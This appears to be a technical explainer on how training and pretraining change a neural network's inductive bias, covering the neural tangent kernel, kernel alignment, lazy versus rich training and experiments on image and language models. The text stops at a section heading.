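# How training and pretraining change a neural network's inductive biases

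## What it means for a network to change its inductive bias

The inductive bias of a learning process is whatever leads it to one function rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Designers supply much of that bias when they choose a type of neural network and a training method. But the network changes as it trains, and a half-trained network may generalize differently from the next batch of data than a new one would. Researchers want to know whether training changes the inductive bias, in which direction, and whether the change helps with new data and tasks.

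### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parts, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as layers of connected processing nodes, where each connection's strength is a weight. An input such as a photograph passes through the layers, and the last layer produces an output such as the label "cat". With different weights, the same photograph might be labelled "dog", so each setting of the weights defines one function from inputs to outputs.

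Training is a search for a good setting of the weights, usually by gradient descent, which starts from random weights. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The algorithm computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (together, these responses form the gradient), moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A checkpoint is the weights at one moment in training. The target function is the true rule that links inputs to labels, and the training examples show its value for only some inputs. A network generalises if it also gives the right outputs for other inputs.

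Developers of large models usually train them in stages. They first pretrain a model on plentiful general data, such as text from across the internet, then fine-tune the resulting weights on a smaller dataset for the task of interest. The safety report gives the example of a general model trained further on radiological images. Because fine-tuning starts from weights shaped by earlier data, a change in inductive bias during training would matter in practice.

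### Why every learner needs a bias

The line y = x and the curve y = x³ − 3x² + 3x both pass exactly through the training points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. The training data alone cannot determine which function a learner chooses. The learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to choose one over the other.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows how to build such a bias with polynomials. The learner may use any power of x, but each coefficient adds a penalty that grows with the power. If the penalty doubles with each power, the line above has a total penalty of 2 and the curve has 62, so the learner chooses the line over the curve. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because the learner can still choose the curve if later data support it. A hard bias would allow only straight lines. Neither kind of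 bias is inherently correct. If the next measurement is (3, 9), the penalty favored the wrong function.

A learner with no bias would have no grounds for any prediction. Suppose every label is 0 or 1 and a learner has seen the labels of all inputs except one. Two rules fit everything it has seen, one assigning 0 to the remaining input and the other assigning 1. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) reviews the general result, by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer, that every learner scores 50% on unseen examples when averaged over all possible problems with two labels. Learning works in practice because real problems are a small and orderly subset of the possible ones. Real data compress well, meaning that a short program can reproduce them, whereas nearly all randomly labelled data do not. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks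 have a matching bias toward simplicity. They found it in the language model GPT-3, more strongly in its larger versions, and also in GPT models with random weights. A network therefore has a bias before training, and any claim that training changes the bias has to start from that initial one.

### Two learners under one name

*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists the sources of a deep network's inductive bias: the architecture, the initial weights, the optimisation algorithm, the training procedure, the stopping rule, the regularisation (any added penalty of the kind Wilson uses) and the loss function. A designer can hold all of these constant throughout training except the initial weights, which change if "initial" means the weights at the start of the next stretch of training.

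"The network" can refer to two different learning procedures, which causes a good deal of confusion about whether training changes its inductive bias. The first is training from random weights, which is defined by an architecture, a distribution for the initial weights, an optimiser and a loss. Training a network this way changes none of these, so the procedure has the same inductive bias each time it is run. The second is continuing to train from a checkpoint. The checkpoint's weights depend on the data seen so far, so continuing from step 20,000 is a different procedure from continuing from step 10,000 and may have a different inductive bias. Training can therefore change a network's inductive bias only in this second sense.

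The bias of "train from random weights" is fixed even though the bias of its checkpoints changes during a run, because each checkpoint is a different learner. The checkpoints' biases result from the fixed procedure and the data together. The idea of a changing bias predates present-day networks. Gordon and desJardins, surveying systems that select their own biases, describe a shift of bias as a search over biases instead of hypotheses.

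*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the checkpoint view. It treats a foundation model (a large pretrained model meant for many uses) as a learning algorithm that takes a small data set and returns a prediction function. The model's inductive bias is the set of functions it tends to return. Researchers can measure this bias by repeatedly fine-tuning the same checkpoint on different small data sets and looking at how the resulting functions extrapolate. Another approach is to compute a quantity called the tangent kernel directly from the checkpoint's gradients.

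In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) trained a network with one hidden layer of 30 units to name artificial objects. Each object was described by 60 binary inputs, 20 each for shape, colour and texture, and its name depended only on its shape. To test for a bias, they showed the network an entirely new object and three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture, and recorded which of the three produced the most similar activity in the hidden layer. With random weights, it was the shape match 35% of the time, the colour match 33% and the texture match 32%. After training on four categories with three examples each, it was the shape match 80% of the time, although every shape in the test was new. In a version with images, training on names that depended on colour produced a colour bias instead, so the bias depended on the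 training data. Feinman and Lake did not train the network further on the new objects, so the test is indirect evidence about what it would go on to learn.

### Four claims of increasing strength

"Training changes the inductive bias" can mean several things, and evidence for a weak version often gets quoted in support of a strong one. It helps to separate four claims:

1. The bias changes. Different checkpoints, given the same new data, would arrive at different functions.
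2. The bias moves toward the target function, so that this function, or parts of it, becomes easier to learn.
3. The change improves generalisation on new data or new tasks.
4. The improvement feeds on itself: a better bias leads to better learning, which leads to a still better bias.

The claim that the bias changes is the easiest of these to believe. Recent evidence from language models supports it, as does the shape experiment. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how these models infer a numerical function from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, and found that they consistently favoured rough functions over smooth ones. Further training shifted this preference toward types of function that had been unlikely before. Such a shift can be of little use, however. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked examples, showed signs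 of overfitting, while reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, appeared to produce changes that generalised better.

Pretraining can change a network's inductive bias without moving it toward the structure behind the data, as Vafa and colleagues found with the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in game transcripts, then fine-tuned each on small data sets in which the label depended only on the position of the pieces. A network biased toward the board position should give the same answer for two transcripts that lead to the same position, and usually different answers for two that lead to different positions. For a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, pretraining barely changed the rate of agreement on identical positions (0.71 untrained, 0.70 pretrained), but the rate at which it distinguished different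 positions fell from 0.84 to 0.62. On a simpler problem, where the hidden state was a location on a line with five places, pretraining a recurrent network improved both scores.

Pretraining had changed the Othello networks' inductive biases, apparently in a particular direction. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat two positions alike when the same moves were legal in both, and legal moves are what a network needs to know for next-move prediction. A bias can evidently move closer to the function that pretraining rewards and still be of little use for a new task that needs the whole board, so improved generalisation needs separate evidence. A better-directed bias may also let a network fit its training data in fewer steps without changing its accuracy on unseen data.

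The strongest claim is that changes in inductive bias are self-reinforcing. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, comes close to this claim when he suggests that gradient descent "already self modifies" to get better at the task at hand. Even a large and useful change in bias would not prove self-reinforcement, because a network could gain a good bias early in training without that bias leading to any further gains.

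### Telling a bias from an answer

This is hard to test, mainly because a network that has already learned the answer looks like one that is biased toward it. A checkpoint that already computes y = x will still compute it after training on the three points from before, because the loss is zero and gradient descent doesn't change the weights. Another checkpoint might start by computing zero everywhere and learn the same line from those points. The final functions alone don't show whether a network had stored the answer or had a bias toward it. If the points are moved to the line y = 5 − 2x, a network biased toward straight lines should find the new line, while having stored y = x is no particular help.

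The same ambiguity affects results on real networks. Wilson cites Gruver and colleagues (2023), who found that image transformers can, after training, treat shifted copies of an image more consistently than convolutional networks, which have that consistency designed into them. This result describes what the trained transformer computes, but doesn't establish what it would learn next. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) similarly distinguishes two possible sources of benefit from pretraining on artificial data: a resemblance between that data and the target data, and a more general change in the model's inductive bias.

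Bias and knowledge are not entirely distinct, since a bias toward shape is also knowledge about how names work. The stronger claims depend on whether what the network acquired helps with functions other than the one it already learned. To test this, an experiment has to hold the task data fixed and vary only the pretraining, since extra task data could otherwise explain any gain. It also has to keep the answer out of the starting checkpoint, which researchers have found several ways to do.

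One way to separate a changed bias from the learned answer is to erase the answer after pretraining. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, do this in a diagonal linear network, a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its output is the difference between a positive and a negative pathway. Before fine-tuning, they set the two pathways equal, so the network returns zero for every input, but the size of the hidden weights still reflects what the network learned in pretraining. They prove that fine-tuning then leads to the function with the lowest value of a certain penalty among all those that fit the new data, and that this penalty can depend on the pretraining task even though the answer has been erased. Ordinary networks have no such pair of pathways, so separating the bias from the answer is harder in them.

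Pretraining can change how a network learns a later task even when the pretraining data don't contain the answer to that task. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) pretrained networks on images with random labels and then fine-tuned them on different images. These networks trained faster than networks that started from scratch, even after accounting for simple effects such as the scale of the weights. The random labels followed no rule that the networks could reuse. According to the researchers' analysis, the networks carried over an alignment between their weights and the main directions in which the images vary. This counts as a change in the learner, though faster training need not mean better generalisation.

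Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, removed natural data from the first stage of training altogether. They pretrained small transformers on output from simple algorithms, such as sequences of balanced brackets, before training them on other tasks. Pretraining on brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98% on a recall test, in which the model must return the value paired with a given key. Pretraining on shuffled sequences, which keep the symbols but lose their order, did no better than no pretraining. Accuracy also dropped steeply when the pretrained weights were shuffled within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The benefit therefore came from structure the network had learned from the data, which could not have been a stored list of the test's answers. It could still have been a specific skill, since matching brackets and looking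 up a key both require finding an earlier symbol.

Comparisons of this kind also depend on the network that gets no pretraining. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated an earlier experiment in which a language model first trains on patterns from cellular automata, grids of symbols that evolve by a fixed rule. With the original set-up, this extra stage improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 5.4%. They then drew some of the initial weights from a much narrower random distribution. Both models improved, but the one without the extra stage improved more, and the gap closed. Networks whose initial weights come from different random distributions are different learners, so a poor choice of distribution can make pretraining look better than it is.

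When Stern and colleagues tuned the initial weights for each method and added the artificial data to a fixed amount of text, pretraining on brackets or automata still helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens (word fragments) of text. By 1 billion tokens the advantage had disappeared. They take this as a sign that artificial data can give a network a useful bias that matters less as the amount of text grows. That is a reasonable reading, since a bias matters most when many functions still fit the data, but a mere head start in training would fade in much the same way.

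## The tangent kernel as a measure of inductive bias

The tangent kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by how much a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other. Researchers can compute it from the network's weights at any point in training and use it to work out which functions that checkpoint would learn quickly and which slowly, without training it further. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) named the kernel and proved that it describes the whole course of training in very wide networks. In ordinary networks, that description is only approximate.

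### From a weight update to a kernel

Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and suppose that the output is a single number. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the output for x changes as that weight changes. If training changes the weights by a small amount Δw, the output changes by approximately

Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δw

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is a first-order approximation: it treats each gradient as constant over the step.

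Gradient descent determines Δw. On a training example xᵢ with label yᵢ, the network's mistake is eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. If the loss is half the sum of the squared mistakes, one step of gradient descent is

Δw = −η Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Putting this into the first formula gives

Δf(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ eᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

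and K is the tangent kernel. When the outputs for two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, K is large, and correcting a mistake on one input also shifts the output for the other. When K is zero, a step on one input leaves the other alone.

A crude two-weight model of photographs shows how this works. Let b be +1 for a photograph taken outdoors and −1 for one taken indoors, and let a be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The model's output is 1.58w₁b + 0.158w₂a, so changing the background weight w₁ moves the output ten times as much as changing the animal weight w₂ by the same amount. The gradient is (1.58b, 0.158a), and after rounding the kernel is K = 2.5bb′ + 0.025aa′. The kernel is 2.475 between a dog outdoors and a cat outdoors, and 2.525 between the dog photograph and itself. Any training step on the dog photograph therefore moves the output for the cat photograph 98% as much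 as it moves the output for the dog photograph.

### Fast and slow patterns

The kernel's values on a set of examples form a matrix with one row and one column per example. The matrix's eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the examples that multiplying by the matrix only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue, λ. The kernel's eigenfunctions extend these patterns to all inputs.

If the network's mistakes follow pattern j, one step of gradient descent multiplies them by 1 − ηλⱼ. Any set of mistakes is a sum of such patterns, and each part shrinks independently of the others. As long as the kernel stays the same and the steps are small, the mistake along pattern j after t steps is

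eⱼ(t) ≈ eⱼ(0) × exp(−ηλⱼt)

The photograph model has two patterns with non-zero eigenvalues across its four possible pictures. One follows the background and has eigenvalue 10, and the other follows the animal and has eigenvalue 0.1. When the learning rate times the number of steps reaches 0.5, exp(−5) of the background mistake remains, or under 1%, compared with exp(−0.05), or about 95%, of the animal mistake. Reducing the animal mistake by the same proportion as the background mistake would take a hundred times as many steps.

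These speeds also affect which function the model learns. Suppose the training data contain only a dog outdoors, labelled +1, and a cat indoors, labelled −1. The rules "dogs are +1" and "outdoors is +1" both fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent learns a function that outputs 0.98 for a cat outdoors, so the model in effect classifies by background. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies this kind of failure in linear networks, whose output is a linear function of the input. It finds that when a shortcut arises because some clusters of training examples are much larger than others, the shortcut corresponds to an eigenfunction with a larger eigenvalue. It also reports similar behaviour in experiments with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network.

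The patterns that a network with random weights learns fastest are usually smooth functions. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, computed the eigenfunctions of such a network's tangent kernel for inputs spaced evenly along a line. They found waves of increasing frequency, with the lowest-frequency waves learned first. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an explainer from a 2022 training programme in AI alignment, shows similar waves and points out that this preference differs from a preference for short programs. For example, a very short program can check whether a list contains an odd number of ones, but neural networks have difficulty learning this function.

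### Scoring a target function

Researchers usually want to know how well the kernel's fast patterns match a particular target function. Kernel alignment measures this. On a fixed set of examples, it is

alignment = Σᵢⱼ yᵢ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) yⱼ ÷ Σᵢ yᵢ²

A pair of similar inputs raises the alignment if their labels have the same sign and lowers it if the signs differ. The alignment is also an average of the kernel's eigenvalues, each weighted by how much of the target lies along its eigenvector.

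In the photograph example, comparing the dog outdoors with all four pictures gives a total of 2.525 + 2.475 + 2.475 + 2.525 = 10 if the target is the background. If the target is the animal, two terms change sign, and the total is 2.525 − 2.475 − 2.475 + 2.525 = 0.1. The other three pictures give the same totals, so the alignment is 10 for the background and 0.1 for the animal. When a target matches a single pattern, its alignment is always that pattern's eigenvalue.

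The kernel norm, by contrast, is larger for targets that are harder to reach. If cⱼ is the amount of the target along pattern j, the squared norm is Σⱼ cⱼ²/λⱼ. For targets scaled so that the squared labels add up to 1, the squared norm is 0.1 for the background and 10 for the animal. In a linearised network, where the first-order approximation replaces the network itself, the norm is the shortest distance that the weights have to travel to produce the target. In the photograph model, w₁ has to move by about 0.32 to produce the background target, and w₂ by about 3.2 to produce the animal target.

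A low norm means that fewer examples are needed, because relatively few functions lie within a short distance of the starting weights. It is therefore less likely that one of them fits the training data by accident and fails elsewhere. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, give the standard bound from kernel theory. The gap between a kernel model's error on its training data and its error on new data is, with high probability, at most of the order of

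√(squared norm × average of K(x, x) ÷ number of examples)

The same guarantee requires a hundred times as many examples for the animal target as for the background target. The bound is an upper limit on the error of a regularised kernel model, so a real network may do better or worse than this ratio suggests.

The norm is difficult to estimate because it depends on the smallest eigenvalues, so researchers more often report alignment. However, high alignment doesn't guarantee a low norm. Suppose a target gives the dog outdoors +1, the cat indoors −1 and the other two pictures 0, so that it lies half along each pattern. Its alignment is 5.05, which seems high. After scaling, its squared norm is also 5.05, about fifty times that of the pure background target, and almost all of it comes from the half along the slow pattern.

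Alignment also depends on the overall size of the kernel. If every gradient doubles, the alignment of every target goes up fourfold, although the network's relative preferences have not changed. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Baratin and colleagues use, removes this effect. It first subtracts averages from the kernel and the labels, so that a constant output earns no credit, and then divides by the size of each:

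CKA = Σᵢⱼ yᵢ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) yⱼ ÷ (‖K‖ × Σᵢ yᵢ²)

Here K and y are the centred versions, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the kernel's squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1. In the photograph model it is almost exactly 1 for the background target and 0.01 for the animal target.

### When the kernel cannot change

The analysis so far treats the kernel as constant. This is correct for the photograph model, whose gradients don't depend on the weights. A real network's gradients do depend on its weights, so each update changes the kernel at least slightly.

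Jacot and colleagues proved that this change vanishes as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, provided that the network's connections scale in a particular way with width. The kernel of a randomly initialised network then approaches a fixed limit, which depends only on the network's depth, its type of neuron and the spread of its initial weights, and stays there throughout training. A wide layer has so many neurons that tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the output, so the gradients, which depend on the individual neurons, stay almost the same.

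With a fixed kernel, the result of training has an exact formula. If the outputs start at zero and training runs until the squared error vanishes, the final function is

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

where X stands for all the training inputs and y for their labels. This is kernel regression, a much older method of prediction. The kernel is settled before the network sees any labels, and it determines which of the functions that fit the data the network will learn. A checkpoint of such a network may hold an answer from earlier training, but the patterns it learns quickly are the same as at the start. In this limit, then, even the weakest claim about a changing bias fails, unless one counts the stored answer itself as a bias.

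Jacot and colleagues also checked how close finite networks come to the limit. They trained four-layer networks with 500 or 10,000 neurons per hidden layer for 200 steps. The narrower network's kernel grew noticeably, while the wider network's kernel stayed almost fixed. They also computed the kernel's leading patterns for 512 images of handwritten digits. The first pattern was nearly constant across the images and had an eigenvalue of 0.0457. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.00108, so it should take about 42 times as long to learn. When they trained networks to produce the second pattern, wider networks followed the predicted exponential curve more closely. Narrow networks seemed to learn it faster, perhaps because a growing kernel has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

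### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any model with adjustable weights, even a narrow one, can keep a nearly constant kernel if its outputs start near zero and are multiplied by a large enough factor. The weights then need to move only a short way to fit the data, so the gradients change little. Chizat and colleagues call this lazy training. In the rich regime, by contrast, the weights move far enough to change both the kernel and the network's internal features.

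A network with two weights can train in either regime. Suppose its output is f(x) = uvx and the target is x, so training has to bring uv to 1. The tangent kernel is (u² + v²)xx′. If training starts from u = 10 and v = 0, u barely changes, v rises to about 0.1, and u² + v² rises from 100 to 100.02. If it starts from u = 0.1 and v = 0, both weights end near 1, and u² + v² rises from 0.01 to 2. Both runs learn the same function, but the kernel grows 200-fold in the second and hardly changes in the first. Because this network has a single input, its kernel can only change in size. In a network with many inputs, the kernel can grow more along some patterns than along others, which would change the network's inductive bias.

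Chizat and colleagues give a test for predicting which regime to expect under squared error:

κ = distance to the target × curvature ÷ (gradient size)²

The distance is between the initial outputs and the target outputs, and the curvature is how fast the gradients change as the weights move. Training is lazy if κ is far below 1, but it can sometimes be lazy even when κ is large. In the two-weight example, κ is 0.01 for the first starting point and 100 for the second.

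Whether an infinitely wide network trains lazily depends on how its output is scaled. In a two-layer network with m hidden neurons, training becomes lazy as m grows if the sum of the neurons' outputs is divided by √m, as in Jacot's set-up. If the sum is divided by m instead, the features can keep changing however wide the network becomes.

Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a target built from three neurons. When the initial weights were small, the network's neurons turned toward the directions of those three. With large initial weights, the network fitted the data just as well while its weights barely moved, but it generalised worse. Convolutional image networks also lost accuracy when trained in the lazy regime, so lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of ordinary networks.

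### The dispute over transfer learning

The online essay *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that if the neural tangent kernel (NTK) cannot change, it is hard to explain why pretraining should help with a new task. (GP stands for Gaussian process, a related model of wide networks.) Pretrained image networks contain neurons that respond to curves or cars, and people usually credit such neurons for the success of fine-tuning. In the fixed-kernel limit, the essay argues, the functions that individual neurons compute don't change, so a car detector would have to exist by chance among the random initial weights. Pretraining could only change the function from which fine-tuning starts.

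John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that useful features might be combinations of many neurons, and that tiny changes in each neuron can add up to a substantial change in a combination. He also pointed out that the starting function can matter a good deal, because when many functions fit the new data, the one that training reaches depends on where it started. He thought it implausible that transfer relied on an entirely different mechanism, since fixed-kernel models seemed to match the performance of real networks on many tasks.

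According to the essay, fixed-kernel networks can still transfer something between tasks, but only the minimum possible. An earlier task helps only if its features relate to the output in the same way in both tasks, so it isn't enough that both involve eyes, for example. Reversing the new task's labels can make the earlier training harmful.

The photograph model shows this. Suppose earlier training has taught it the correct rule for animals, +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. If it is then trained on the dog outdoors and the cat indoors with those same labels, it makes no mistakes and keeps the rule, which is better than starting from zero. If the labels are instead reversed, so that dogs are −1 and cats are +1, the model corrects its mistakes mainly through the background, as before, and outputs −2.96 for a cat outdoors when the correct output is +1. Starting from zero, it would have output −0.98,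 which is also wrong but less so. A model that had learned a bias toward using the animal, rather than just one rule about animals, would have adapted to the reversed labels.

The author's narrower claim looks right to me as a matter of mathematics, but it leaves room for a fixed kernel of another kind.

The argument is about the kernel of a network with random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained checkpoint, whose kernel may be quite different, so fine-tuning could be lazy even if pretraining was not.

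Recent work applies this approach to language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty that holds the weights close to their pretrained values, which keeps the kernel nearly constant, and uses the kernel's properties to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will perform. Because the penalty produces the laziness, the result doesn't establish that ordinary fine-tuning is lazy. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, extend the kernel theory to pretrained starting weights. They link the amount of data that fine-tuning needs to how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues fall off, and offer this as a reason a few passes through the data are often enough. Both papers take the pretrained kernel as given. A fixed kernel may well describe what happens after pretraining,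 but it can't explain how pretraining produced a useful kernel.

### Testing the measure on real networks

Ordinary networks are not fully lazy, so only experiments can show whether the kernel provides any reliable information about them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this in 2021 with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs. They computed the kernel of a network with random weights and took its eigenfunctions in order of decreasing eigenvalue. For each eigenfunction, they replaced the real labels with +1 where the eigenfunction was positive and −1 where it was negative. This gave them a series of tasks with identical images but steadily lower kernel alignment.

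They then trained a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network called LeNet, and ResNet-18 on these tasks. Accuracy on held-out images fell steadily from the first eigenfunctions to the later ones in both the real networks and their linearised versions. The real networks also took more steps to fit the later targets, and their weights moved further. The order of difficulty was the same with a different optimiser, Adam, and the two smaller networks showed the same trend on images of handwritten digits. A network and its linearised version often differed widely in accuracy, so the kernel could help predict which tasks were harder, but not how accurate a network would be on them.

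Turning each eigenfunction into labels of +1 and −1 discards some information, but the labels still correlated closely with the original function (about 0.78). A more serious concern is that the targets came from the kernel itself. Real tasks are not eigenfunctions, and the ranking might not hold for them.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore ran another test with linear targets. Each data set had 10,000 training examples, and the label depended only on which side of a flat boundary the input lay. The data sets differed only in the direction that carried the label, and every other direction contained random noise. The tasks would be equally difficult for a learner with no preference among directions, but earlier work had found that convolutional networks learn some directions much more easily than others.

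The researchers derived a formula for the alignment of a linear target when the inputs are normally distributed. It measures how strongly the network's gradients change, on average, as the input moves in the target's direction. They used it to rank the directions before any training, and the convolutional networks did better on the directions with higher predicted alignment. This is stronger evidence than the relabelled photographs, because flat boundaries are an independently chosen family of targets. Still, both tests used small image networks and two-way labels, and measured the kernel only at random initial weights. They support using the kernel to rank tasks for a new network, but don't establish whether it ranks them equally well for a large pretrained model.

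### What the kernel leaves out

The kernel describes a network at a single checkpoint. If later training moves the weights far, the gradients change and the kernel's predictions become less reliable. Quintin Pope, reviewing this research in 2022, noted that some regularities of learning appear only over many steps, apparently including the scaling laws that relate performance to the amount of data. A kernel from one checkpoint can miss these. Computing the kernel at several checkpoints shows that it changes during training but does not explain how each kernel develops into the next.

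It also leaves out the optimiser's biases. The derivation above assumes plain gradient descent with very small steps. Real training uses larger steps and random batches of examples, and Pope's review covers evidence that both push networks toward flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. Adam adds another bias by rescaling the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. In the photograph model, this would move the two weights by roughly equal amounts, and the output for a cat outdoors would be about 0.82 instead of 0.98. The kernel at the starting point is the same for both optimisers, so it cannot account for the difference.

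Computing the kernel also takes a lot of time and memory. For ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues needed up to 32 hours on four GPUs. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, estimates that storing the gradients of a language model with 100 million weights, for 1,000 examples and 100 possible outputs, would take 40,000 gigabytes. Some methods find the leading patterns without storing the gradients, but they recover only a small part of the kernel.

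For AI safety, the tangent kernel's most important limitation is that its eigenfunctions are hard to translate into concepts. It is easy to sort waves by frequency and say that a network learns the low-frequency ones first, but both Pope and *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* acknowledge that it is much harder to say which combination of eigenfunctions would amount to honesty or deception. Pope suggested looking at pretrained language models, whose kernels might already favour more meaningful patterns, but in 2022 he knew of no one who had tried.

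Lin has since begun this work on Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model. She collected 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories and computed the 25 leading kernel patterns for one set of weights in each of the model's 18 layers. She then checked whether any of these patterns separated passages by the grammar of the next word, such as whether it was a noun or a past-tense verb. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best pattern scored 0.99 for nouns and 0.76 for determiners (words such as "the"). The kernel patterns beat a standard analysis of the model's internal activity on 13 of 14 grammatical features.

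The kernel of a pretrained model can evidently contain meaningful patterns, since grammar is closer to a human concept than a sine wave is. But Lin already had labels for the features she looked for, and software can tag nouns far more reliably than anyone can tag honesty. Her results are also correlational. She did not test whether changing a pattern would change the model's behaviour, or whether the model would learn a new task more easily if the task followed one of these patterns.

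## Does the kernel move toward the target function?

In small image networks, the kernel does move toward the target function. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups computed the tangent kernel at successive checkpoints of ordinary training runs and found that the patterns a network learns fastest under that kernel came to resemble the target function. Most of the movement favours the one function the network is learning, which limits how much it can help with other tasks. Work from 2025 and 2026 has found similar movement in a few small transformers, but kernel measurements on larger language models have so far mostly been used to study other questions.

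### The disk experiment

Baratin and colleagues first used points spread evenly over a square, labeled by whether they lay inside a central disk that covered half of the square. They trained a fully connected network, six layers deep and 256 neurons wide, and computed its tangent kernel during training. Because each input has only two coordinates, they could plot each of the kernel's eigenfunctions over the square.

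After some training, the circular boundary of the disk, the most important feature of the task, appeared among the top eigenfunctions. The eigenvalues also spread apart, which concentrated fast learning on a few eigenfunctions. The 20th eigenvalue was 1.5% of the first before training and 0.2% of it after 2,000 steps. Since eigenvalues set learning speeds, the network would have learned the 20th eigenfunction about 67 times more slowly than the first before training, and about 500 times more slowly after 2,000 steps.

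### Measurements on photographs

The pictures come from one network on an artificial task, so Baratin and colleagues also measured how the kernel changed in VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, as it learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10. At each checkpoint they computed the kernel on batches of 100 images. The network has a separate output for each class, so the matrix has one row for each combination of image and class, or 1,000 rows.

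By the time the network classified every training image correctly, the largest eigenvalue and the average eigenvalue had both grown more than 100-fold. If all eigenvalues had grown equally, this would only have acted like a higher learning rate. In fact the large ones grew faster than the small ones, which the researchers summarised with a number called the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ μⱼ ln μⱼ), where μⱼ = λⱼ ÷ Σₖ λₖ

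A kernel with N equal eigenvalues has an effective rank of N. The photograph model from the previous section, with eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, has an effective rank of about 1.06, because one pattern accounts for almost all of its learning speed. In VGG19, the effective rank fell early in training to less than 10% of its starting value, and the largest 40 of 1,000 eigenvalues came to make up more than 70% of the total.

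A kernel could also concentrate on the wrong patterns, so the effective rank alone doesn't show movement toward the target. To measure that movement, Baratin and colleagues computed the kernel's centred kernel alignment (CKA) with the class labels, which rose during training. They saw the same trend in ResNet-18 and in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits. When they used only the gradients for a single layer's weights, the CKA of several middle layers passed 0.5. The last few layers scored lower than the researchers had expected, for reasons they couldn't explain.

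### Training on wrong labels

One could object that a rising alignment with the labels is unremarkable, because training pushes the network to output those labels. If the kernel merely reflects whatever labels the network is trained on, it would align just as well with meaningless labels after training on them.

Baratin and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the training labels with random ones. They then computed the CKA on the training images with this partly randomized set of labels, and on test images with correct labels. A kernel that reflected only the training labels should have a higher CKA on the training images. With a lot of label noise, the CKA was instead much higher on the test images while test accuracy was still rising. The kernel had therefore aligned with the rule behind the correct labels, even though many of the training labels did not follow it.

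This answers the objection for early training. Later, the network began to fit the wrong labels and its test accuracy fell. The effective rank on the training images then rose again, as one would expect if the kernel were spreading out to fit exceptions. The alignment of individual layers tended to peak around when test accuracy did. The direction in which a kernel moves evidently depends on what the network is learning at the time, which can include noise.

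The test images also belonged to the same ten classes as the training images. The experiment shows that the kernel can learn a rule as well as a list of labels, but it tested only the rule that the network was learning anyway.

### Easy and difficult examples

Baratin and colleagues also tested whether the kernel aligns with all parts of a data set at the same pace. They mixed 10,000 ordinary images of handwritten digits with 1,000 difficult examples. In one version, the difficult examples were digits with random labels. In the other, they were handwritten Japanese characters, which look broadly similar to the digits but follow a different rule. They trained a six-layer network on each mixture and measured the CKA separately on equal numbers of easy and difficult training examples.

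Alignment rose faster on the easy examples and reached a higher level. On the Japanese characters, which do follow a rule, it also rose later in training. The kernel seems to adapt first to the patterns that are easy for the network to learn, and so to favour them further before it adapts to the difficult ones. The gap between the two groups was larger in deeper networks but lasted for fewer steps. The easy examples also outnumbered the difficult ones by ten to one, so part of the gap may be due to rarity rather than difficulty.

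### Mostly one function gains

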